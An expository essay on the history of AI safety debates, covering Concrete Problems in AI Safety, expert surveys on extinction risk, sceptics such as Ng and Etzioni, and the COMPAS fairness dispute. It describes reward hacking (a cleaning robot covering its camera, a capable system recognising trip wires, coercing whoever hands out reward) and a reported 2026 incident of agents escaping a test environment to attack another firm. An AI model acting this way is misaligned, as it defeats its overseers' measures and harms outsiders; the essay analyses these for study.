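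The intelligence explosion comes last on this list. Russell and colleagues introduced it by citing a report from an earlier panel of AI researchers, who were sceptical overall but still wanted more research. Their most direct statement about machines that could "threaten humanity" is quoted from a Stanford study. Bostrom classified disasters by whether humanity could recover from them, but Russell and colleagues divided research by how capable the machines would be. A war started accidentally by autonomous weapons is therefore a short-term problem in their scheme, however many people it kills.

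"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. A homeowner pays a modest premium because a fire is possible, even if it is unlikely. The paper argued that few researchers could be confident that the chance of very capable AI was negligible, given how badly such predictions had gone before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Confident predictions of success in AI have also failed, so the record supports doubt in both directions. That doubt is enough to justify some spending but not to settle how much, because nobody had figures for superintelligence comparable to insurers' data on house fires.

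### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed a list of experiments based on the engineering view. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined an accident as a case in which a system that designers built and deployed for a certain objective produced harmful and unexpected results. A hospital program that ranks poor patients too low would count as an accident, but a government's use of face recognition to track dissidents would not, because the system does what its owners want.

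They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- Reward hacking: the robot finds a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted.
- Scalable oversight: the robot cannot ask about every object it finds, so it has to work out for itself that a sweet wrapper is rubbish and a phone is not.
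- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its job on factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

The first two problems arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. Scalable oversight matters when the designer can recognise good work but cannot practically check it often. In the last two cases, the objective is right, but the robot does harm because of what it has not yet learned.

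### How the cleaning robot cheats

This example of reward hacking uses invented numbers. Suppose the designer gives the robot one point for every minute in which its camera shows no mess. The robot works an eight-hour day, and the office takes an hour to clean. If the robot cleans the office first, it earns nothing for an hour and then 420 points. If it covers its camera as soon as it starts, it earns 480 points and the office stays dirty. A robot that is better at earning points will therefore do less cleaning.

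A designer could reward a cleaning robot for each mess it removes, but the robot could then get more reward by making messes. If the designer instead rewarded it for the amount of bleach it used, since more cleaning normally takes more bleach, the robot could pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues connected this failure to Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target.

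A limit on the total reward would not solve the problem either. With a limit of 400 points a day, the robot would reach the maximum whether it cleaned the office or covered its camera, so it would still have no reason to clean. The designer might instead plant a weakness in the system and shut the robot down for exploiting it. Amodei and colleagues thought such a "trip wire" could help, but a sufficiently capable robot might recognise it and cheat in a less obvious way. They also warned that having a person hand out the reward gives the machine a reason to coerce or harm that person.

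By 2016, machines had already met their stated goals in unintended ways. In one experiment, an evolutionary program had to design a circuit that kept time, and it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues accepted that engineers could usually correct such failures in simple systems without much harm. Bostrom thought this kind of trial and error would fail for superintelligence. His machine that puts electrodes in its sponsor's brain goes wrong in the same way as the robot that covers its camera, but the robot's owner can correct the fault and try again.

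### The case for leaving out extreme scenarios

Amodei and colleagues did not object in principle to thinking about superintelligence. They said they left it aside because people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, and because such scenarios can lead to speculative discussions "that lack precision". *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper, described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" (Olah, 2016).

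Defining problems precisely made experiments possible. To study side effects, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a simple simulated room in which an agent has to move a block past a number of vases. The vases stand in new positions each time, and nobody tells the agent to avoid them. Other researchers can then judge a proposed method by whether the agent breaks fewer vases. In 2016 nobody could run a comparable experiment on the treacherous turn, because no machine was capable enough to attempt one.

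The engineering view also let people work together without first agreeing about the distant future. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% and a colleague who puts it at zero can both want a robot to avoid knocking over a vase. This was useful because many researchers did not want to discuss the distant future. In *Transcript*, a Future of Life Institute podcast (Conn, 2016), the host recalls watching that summer's White House meetings on AI and noticing how often researchers insisted that the talks cover only short-term issues.

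The approach had a lasting influence on research, although its polite tone was probably not the main reason. Practical work on alignment grew slowly after 2016 and began to grow quickly only around 2020, when large language models arrived. These models had many useful abilities, but it was difficult to get them to use those abilities on request. Alignment methods helped, which gave companies a commercial reason to use them. Many researchers joined the field for that reason, without having changed their minds about the risk of extinction.

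### Whether the engineering view hid its authors' reasons

Some people who worried about extinction later thought the field had given up too much to become respectable. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger reported in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested that computer scientists were not used to writing about the harm their work might do, and that the subject's association with science fiction put some academics off. They also suggested that, since most work relevant to human survival was also relevant to smaller problems, researchers tended to explain it in terms of those problems, which were more concrete.

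One AI professor who worked through these years recalls that AI safety entered mainstream research in a sanitised form, with existential risk left out to suit everyone else. Even in the early 2020s, by this account, researchers who feared extinction would hint at the subject and watch how colleagues reacted before saying more. By then most of the field accepted alignment as a real technical problem but usually did not see it as an existential one. This is one person's memory, and the professor later helped start a public statement about extinction, but the account fits what Critch and Krueger found in the research agendas.

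A careful reader of *Concrete Problems* could see its connection to research on existential risk. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's book in their introduction, described MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute near the end, and disclosed Christiano's grant. They also argued that their research would be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. But they placed those institutes in a "Futurist Community" and contrasted its philosophical work with their own experiments, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that the two groups cared about different things.

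The obvious reply to the charge is that a method's usefulness doesn't depend on why it was developed. A method that stops a robot from covering its camera works whether its inventor was worried about dirty offices or human extinction. Critch and Krueger largely agreed. They called the overlap between large and small safety problems "a feature, not a bug" because it gives people with different concerns something to work on together.

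The best answer to that reply is in their own paper, where they warned that a technique might work on existing systems, fail on more powerful ones, and leave people with a false sense of security. For example, a team that cares only about cleaning robots can test its trip wire, find that it catches every attempt to cheat, and reasonably stop there. A team worried about superintelligence also has to ask what happens when the machine can recognise the trip wire, and may decide that the method is not worth developing. A researcher's motives do not affect whether a result is true, but they do affect which problems seem solved. Critch and Krueger therefore considered how each of 29 research areas might help or harm humanity's chances of survival.

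Critch and Krueger also thought that AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence, so it would be a mistake to wait for superintelligence before raising the subject. They did not claim that the systems of 2020 were that dangerous. Self-driving cars, for example, could kill individual people but not humanity. Critch and Krueger hoped that some of the methods for making these cars safe would also work for more powerful machines.

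### What belongs to AI safety

By 2025 the argument had become a dispute about what "AI safety" should cover. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) proposed that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They contrasted this broad definition with two narrower ones. Under the "catastrophic conception", AI safety is mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under the "engineering conception", it is a branch of safety engineering, defined by that discipline's methods.

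Harding and Kirk-Giannini's first argument against the catastrophic conception of AI safety was that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because both were in the text it learned from. A field that studied only the bomb instructions would miss this common cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also feared that companies could use talk of distant catastrophes to look responsible while resisting effective regulation.

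They also rejected the engineering conception, because it would exclude safety work that doesn't use engineering methods, such as Bostrom's argument that intelligence and goals are independent and most proposals for governing AI. This objection does not apply to *Concrete Problems*, since Amodei and colleagues recommended engineering methods without claiming that all safety work had to use them.

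Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is less convincing than their argument about common causes. They imagine a community that ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent, and conclude that it would do better than one restricted to catastrophes. This is true if the community ranks the projects correctly, but real researchers often cannot, and a narrower field may do its own job well because its members share a purpose and know what the others are doing. The broad definition also does not settle the main disagreement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes will not rank highest, but somebody who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives could adopt their definition and still rank preventing extinction first every time.

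Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, approached the same dispute by counting papers. They worried that linking AI safety to existential risk could exclude researchers with other concerns, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general. In November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and found 2,666. They added another 117 by following references from eleven influential works, including *Concrete Problems* and the research priorities of 2015. After reading abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383, about one in seven.

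These papers fall into eight groups according to the kind of risk they address. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as blurred images or wrongly labelled examples that cause a program to make mistakes. The next largest dealt with monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing why a neural network gives a particular answer. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as machines that tamper with their own rewards, and only some of its papers discussed existential risk directly. The number of publications had increased since 2016.

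The review shows that a large body of safety research has little to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about what people in the field care about, because its method favours that conclusion. A search for "robust" will find many papers on blurred images, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh removed papers that gave no clear safety motive. People worried about existential risk do much of their writing in unreviewed papers and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mostly left these out, which they acknowledged as a limitation. A search of only the forums would probably have given the opposite impression.

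Other critics say that both the engineering view and the existential-risk view give too little attention to the people AI already affects. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe compare three of the original paper's five problems with real cases to look for what the technical descriptions leave out.

### The return of extinction in public statements

While this dispute went on, AI researchers began to discuss extinction openly again. From 2021, and more strongly in 2022, established AI professors began to tell colleagues that they were seriously worried about it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed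 it. LeCun had signed the 2015 letter with them but did not sign this statement.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had argued in a co-written paper seven years earlier that people can discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios. An engineer can, without contradiction, leave extinction out of a paper on cleaning robots and still want governments to know about the risk. Unlike the signatories of 2015, who agreed on what researchers should do without naming the danger, those of 2023 named the danger without saying how it might come about or what anyone should do.

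Later statements have combined extinction with other concerns or replaced it with them. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a letter that covered both present harms and emerging threats. In February 2024 the institute and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, published another letter that listed ungoverned AI alongside the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

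The institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has more than 134,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. The introduction mentions possible extinction, but only after economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control. The requirement for public support is new. Under the engineering view of 2015, a system that did what its makers wanted would have been good enough, but the statement would keep the ban in place even for a perfectly controllable superintelligence if most people did not want it.

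The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 goes further in the same direction. The institute's summary describes a bad future, in which companies replace people in ever more roles and unaccountable institutions accumulate power, and a good one, in which trustworthy AI protects dignity and liberty and strengthens communities. The summary focuses mainly on who controls AI, which Hawking and his colleagues had treated in 2014 as the short-term question, and does not mention extinction.

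## The view that the danger was too distant to work on

Russell and colleagues had compared long-term safety research to home insurance, which covers an unlikely fire for a modest payment. Several well-known computer scientists thought it was too early for such research. Most of them thought superintelligence was so far off, and so unlike any existing program, that people worrying about it in 2015 had nothing to work on. They did not claim that it would be harmless.

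### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 a journalist asked him about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. In the interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might settle Mars in a few hundred years and then die there of pollution, he argued, but nobody could usefully do anything about that now. He thought evil AI could be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

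Ng had a technical reason for this view. Translation programs had processed nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people learn differently and that human-level AI would need ideas nobody had yet. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora, he added that almost all the value of deep learning still came from labelled examples, which were in limited supply. He called killer AI "a phantom" that was already drawing resources away from problems such as lost jobs.

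The comparison with Mars assumes that people would have plenty of warning. Rockets and settlers would have to arrive long before any crowding, but a breakthrough in AI might come with much less warning. Ng wrote in the same answer that researchers were hoping for a breakthrough and that none of them could predict when it would come, which is hard to reconcile with a danger hundreds of years away. He was less hostile to research than his slogan suggests. Fortune (2016) reports that he did not object to committees on the subject, but did not want to sit on one.

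### Intelligence without autonomy

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI thought people were confusing intelligence with autonomy. In a December 2014 essay, quoted by his department at the University of Washington in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared the fear that AI would pursue its own purposes to a fear that a calculator would start making its own calculations. He added that programs could not yet pass a science test for fourth-graders (aged nine or ten). In a passage reposted by the blog The Dragon's Tales (2014), he traced the fear to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's "Frankenstein Complex", a dread of mechanical men that grows as they come closer to us.

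Etzioni also claimed that "full" AI was far less likely to emerge within 25 years than an asteroid was to wipe out humanity. By Bostrom's figures, the chance of an object a kilometre across hitting Earth in any 25 years is about 1 in 20,000, and few such strikes would kill everyone. Taken literally, Etzioni's claim means he was more than 99.99% sure that full AI would not emerge in that time. He probably meant the comparison as a flourish, but nothing in the essay supports that much confidence.

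Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is sound. In a 2017 lecture, he called AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a Go champion, "a fancy calculator" that did not even know it had won. But the machine in Bostrom's paperclip story, like AlphaGo, does not invent its own purpose. Engineers can also give a program autonomy by letting it act without asking permission.

### Lanier's comparison with religion

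In *The Myth Of AI*, an essay on the website Edge, the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that the debate was really about religion. He thought technical people who had rejected traditional religion were rebuilding it. They expected an end of days, after which a being with supreme power would run the world. Lanier liked the algorithms, and had been chief scientist of a company whose pattern-recognition work Google bought. But he thought the mythology caused damage, because inflated promises led to disappointment, lost funding and ruined careers. He argued that it also hid the millions of human translators whose work made translation programs possible and who received nothing for it. He compared the owners of the computers to a priesthood that lives on labour supposedly done for a god.

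Lanier asked his readers to imagine cheap drones that can kill people, sent out by teenagers, terrorists or an AI. He thought it hardly mattered whether a person or an AI sent them, because the drones do the killing, and that talk of AI let people avoid the political problem of controlling drones. This argument is persuasive if the AI is no cleverer than the teenagers, but Bostrom was worried about an AI that could outplan the police.

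A fear can resemble religion and still be correct. A forecast of an asteroid strike also predicts an end of days, and astronomers check it by calculating the orbit. Lanier's better point was that nobody had a comparable way to check forecasts about AI. Accelerating progress does not show that a goal is near if nobody knows how far away it is. The same ignorance counts against Ng's figure of hundreds of years.

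### Why early work might be wasted

Ng's slogan contains a serious argument that safety research can start too early. An engineer in 1850 who wanted to make air travel safe could have studied balloons for thirty years and learned very little about jet engines or air traffic control. If human-level AI depends on ideas nobody has yet, a safety researcher in 2015 is in much the same position. In that case, money would do more good if it were spent on existing problems, or saved until researchers know what kind of machine they have to make safe.

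Many leading deep-learning researchers held some version of this view. Slate Star Codex observed that sceptics in the press kept making two points: AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path to it, and demands to ban AI research were foolish. The blog accepted both points and suggested that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. That left a narrower dispute over whether a small amount of research on the risk should begin early.

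Some safety problems depend little on the machine's design. An owner can reward the wrong thing, as with the cleaning robot, whatever kind of program it runs. It is also hard to know when to stop waiting. McAllester recalled that the AI pioneer John McCarthy put human-level AI between five and five hundred years away. If safety work takes twenty years, waiting makes sense if AI is centuries away but could be disastrous if it is five years away.

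Etzioni later suggested watching for warning signs, as miners watched canaries. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists as signs fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate learning problems for themselves, and limited versions of the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He thought the full Turing test would come too late to serve as a warning. His proposal improves on Ng's argument because it gives people a reason to stop waiting, but it works only if the signs appear long before the danger.

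Events since 2015 give each side some support. Practical alignment research grew late, once there were language models to test, as one would expect from Ng's argument. But the tests for concealment and resistance to shutdown drew on ideas that Omohundro and Bostrom had developed long before any machine could do either.

### The exchange in MIT Technology Review

In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers sent a survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior scientists it had honoured for their work. The only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, and it included Bostrom's definition of the term. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

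That September, Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review with the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him.

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the survey had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. The same answers could have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Müller and Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would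 be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This figure, like Urban's, combines moderately bad outcomes with catastrophes.

Dafoe and Russell mainly argued that the case made in *Superintelligence* does not depend on advanced AI arriving soon. Bostrom had written that his argument did not assume an imminent breakthrough, and he thought the experts he surveyed gave too little weight to later arrival dates. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

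They were right about the survey and the book, but they did not refute Ng's argument. Someone can believe that superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it came and still think the research should wait. The comparison with climate change does not help much, because in 2016 people could already measure carbon dioxide and build wind turbines, while nobody had a design for a superintelligence.

In a friendly response in November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. According to Inverse, he considered malevolent AI a reasonable subject on a scale of fifty or a hundred years. He therefore disagreed with Russell much more about how urgent the danger was than about whether it could ever be real.

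### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times about when advanced AI might arrive and what its effects might be. The project is led by Katja Grace, who had run the reading group on Bostrom's book. The table gives the year by which the researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

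| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by | Median probability of the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The last column combines two questions. For 2016 and 2022, it gives the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). For 2023 and 2024, it gives the chance of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is close to Bostrom's idea of existential catastrophe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends combining such answers because four versions of the question produced similar results in 2023.

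The latest date is close to the 2040 date in Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose respondents also gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2075. Slate Star Codex warned, though, that people who took it seriously might have been more likely to reply.

Many researchers thought there was some chance of disaster, even if they doubted the usual argument for it. In a 2016 survey, half of respondents put the chance that the intelligence-explosion argument was broadly correct at 40% or less. That year, 47% wanted safety research to have higher priority. The share was 68% in a similar survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 72% in AI Impacts' latest survey.

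The researchers differ widely, which the median does not show. In the latest survey, a quarter put the chance of disaster at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, from which Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field cannot agree on anything. A few very high answers pull the average up to 18.3%. Portfolio adds that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about something else.

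Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited to the latest survey replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. The results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported a median answer of around 50% to a similar question among the audience at a Harvard talk.

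The forecasts also depend on wording. The date moved from 2042 to 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement, and the survey team cannot fully explain the gap. There are no past superintelligences to check the answers against, so the figures measure how worried informed people are rather than the risk itself.

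The word "catastrophic" can also mislead, because it can describe harms much smaller than those humanity has recovered from. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. A million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic.

### Which forecasts failed

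In 2016, researchers thought human-level AI was 45 years away. Eight years later, that date was 37 years away, but researchers then expected human-level AI in 18 years. The change shows that forecasters had abandoned the old date, but not that the new one is right.

Etzioni's evidence about school tests was soon out of date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by April 2026 the best AI model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. In May, METR, which runs this benchmark, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could complete tasks that take 16 hours or more, at the easier standard of 50% success. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The shortage of labelled examples that Ng described also mattered less than he expected,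 because language models learn mainly from ordinary text.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made an early forecast that looks much better. He predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s and that many people would not accept that it had. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (October 2026) reported that 22% of 103 researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews said artificial general intelligence already existed, meaning AI that can match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

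The sceptics were partly right. None of the fellows in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years, and ten years later only about 6% of Cybernews' respondents thought it had arrived. Just over half thought even general intelligence still needed a fundamental breakthrough, much as Ng had said. The sample is small, but the respondents publish research on AI.

An incident in July 2026 bears on Etzioni's comparison of AI to a calculator. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environment and attacked another AI firm. METR investigated and thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. Unlike a calculator, the agents took harmful steps that nobody had asked for. This is the kind of failure Bostrom described, even if, as Etzioni could argue, the agents had no purposes of their own because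 people had set the test. The harm was recoverable, so the incident is evidence about autonomy and control, not about extinction.

### Changes of mind and remaining doubts

Hinton and Bengio both played down the danger in the mid-2010s but later changed their minds. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Hinton now considers a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", though he says nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio explained that researchers had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it might now take only a few years. Christiano had never dismissed the danger, but in 2014 he thought a sudden jump in ability was unlikely. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk"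 of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Other sceptics had doubts that did not depend on the danger being distant, so faster progress gave them less reason to change their minds. Lanier (2023) still held that there is no AI, only a new form of collaboration between people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes LeCun as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero.

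A person can be wrong about timing and right about extinction, because the risk has two parts:

chance of extinction from superintelligence = chance that someone builds it × chance that it then kills everyone.

Ng and Etzioni argued mostly about whether and when anyone would build advanced AI. Even if they were wrong about that, the machine would not necessarily kill everyone. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts seem to separate the question of timing from the question of danger. Between 2022 and 2023, their expected date moved twelve years closer, while their median probability of the worst outcomes stayed at 5%. Timing still affects the danger indirectly, since an earlier arrival leaves less time to make the machine safe.

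Some people in AI still accept the argument from distance. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, and 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Most respondents overall had at best heard the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the shared sub-goals in Bostrom's argument. Field concludes that better explanations would help. They may, but people who find a danger implausible also have little reason to read about it.

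## The view that AI's present harms should come first

Ng and Etzioni objected that superintelligence was too far away to work on. Other critics cared much less about when it would arrive than about whom AI was already hurting. A faulty program that lengthens a prisoner's sentence does harm even if superintelligence is centuries away. Their best-known early evidence came from ProPublica, an American newsroom, in May 2016. A year earlier, many of the people who warned about superintelligence had also drawn attention to a nearer danger.

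### The letter on autonomous weapons

In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Hawking, Musk and Russell signed it, and so did LeCun, who played down the danger from superintelligence. The signatories thought such weapons were years rather than decades away. Unlike nuclear bombs, the weapons would need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords once a major power began making them. They also thought the weapons were well suited to assassination and to killing members of a chosen ethnic group.

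Their argument doesn't depend on any of Bostrom's premises about a machine's goals, because they feared drones that would follow a dictator's orders perfectly. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), a paper on how researchers divide up the ethics of AI, lists autonomous weapons among the usual examples of "near-term" issues, along with privacy, biased algorithms and crashes by self-driving cars. Such issues tend to be concrete and fairly well understood.

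The letter is evidence that people who feared extinction did not ignore everything else. It is weaker evidence of concern about present harms, because it too was a warning about the future. The victims it described were still hypothetical, and it sought a government ban on a product rather than compensation for anyone.

### "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem"

In a June 2016 New York Times essay, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford wrote about people whom AI had already harmed. She named Musk and Bostrom and called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from discrimination by existing software. Google's photo app had labelled Black people as gorillas. Researchers had found that Google showed women fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs than it showed men. Police forces were using records of past crime to decide where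 to patrol, which could send more officers to heavily policed neighbourhoods and so produce more arrests there.

Crawford's explanation was that the loudest people in the debate were mostly wealthy white men. They were unlikely to be harmed by a biased loan program or police algorithm, so a machine smarter than themselves could seem the greatest threat. Their circumstances may explain why they overlooked some dangers, but they do not show that these men were wrong about superintelligence.

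That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) were more constructive. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, they called for "social-systems analyses", which would study a technology's effects on its social, cultural and political setting. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI, and they observed that hospitals and courts already used autonomous systems without an agreed way to assess the lasting effects on people. One of their examples is an app that checks whether patients take their medicine and reports to the doctor. An engineer might test whether the app detects a missed dose, while a social-systems analysis would also examine how the reports change the relationship between doctor and patient.

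According to the article's summary, fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. The White House workshops don't fit this claim well, because researchers there reportedly often insisted on keeping to short-term issues. The complaint that researchers lacked methods for studying deployed systems is more convincing, and that lack would have been a problem even without fears about the future.

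### ProPublica's study of a risk score

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* begins with two thefts in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth 80 dollars in total, and dropped them when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted tools worth 86 dollars. A program called COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had faced no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

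ProPublica also examined the scores of a whole county, because two cases chosen by journalists cannot establish a pattern. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, based it on 137 questions. None is about race, but some are about whether a parent ever went to prison or how many friends use illegal drugs. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They matched names and birth dates to criminal records and looked for a new offence within two years, the period that Northpointe used. They checked 400 matches and found errors in just under 4%.

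The main comparison covered 7,214 people and treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

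ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more often rated low risk. After adjusting for earlier crimes, age, sex and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score. The separate score for violent crime was inaccurate for defendants of all races, and only 20% of the people it marked as likely to commit a violent offence did so.

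### Two meanings of a fair score

Northpointe replied that its test was unbiased because it was about equally predictive for both races, as the second row of the table suggests. The company thought a difference in error rates was the natural result of applying one rule to groups with different rates of arrest. ProPublica accepted that this was true but said it was "not the whole story". A judge wants to know how often people with high scores are arrested again, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway.

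An invented example shows how a score can be equally predictive for two groups and still make such unequal errors. Suppose a high score means a 60% chance of a new arrest and a low score means a 20% chance in both groups. Group A has 1,000 people, and police will arrest 500 of them again. For the scores to be accurate, the program has to rate 750 people high, 300 of whom will not be arrested again. So 60% of the 500 people who will not be arrested again get a high score. Group B also has 1,000 people, but police will arrest only 300 of them again. The program then rates 250 people high, 100 of whom will not be arrested again, which is 14% of the 700 such people in the group. Among people who will not be arrested again, those in Group A are therefore about four times as likely to get a high score.

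*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that this conflict is almost unavoidable. The proof starts from three conditions. Scores should be accurate within each group, so that about 60% of the people given a 60% risk reoffend. The average score of people who will not reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who will.

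The proof takes only a few lines. Let p be the share of a group that will reoffend, x the average score of those who will not, and y the average score of those who will. If the scores are accurate, the average score of the whole group equals p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which means (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

The fairness conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups. If the groups have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, meaning the program predicts everyone's future perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that approximate fairness has the same problem. Their result also applies to human judges, so replacing COMPAS with a person would not remove the conflict. It doesn't determine which condition a court should give up.

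People easily confuse the two kinds of error rate. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote at one point that 45% of Black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified. By its own counts, the figure is 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants. The 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who were rated higher risk.

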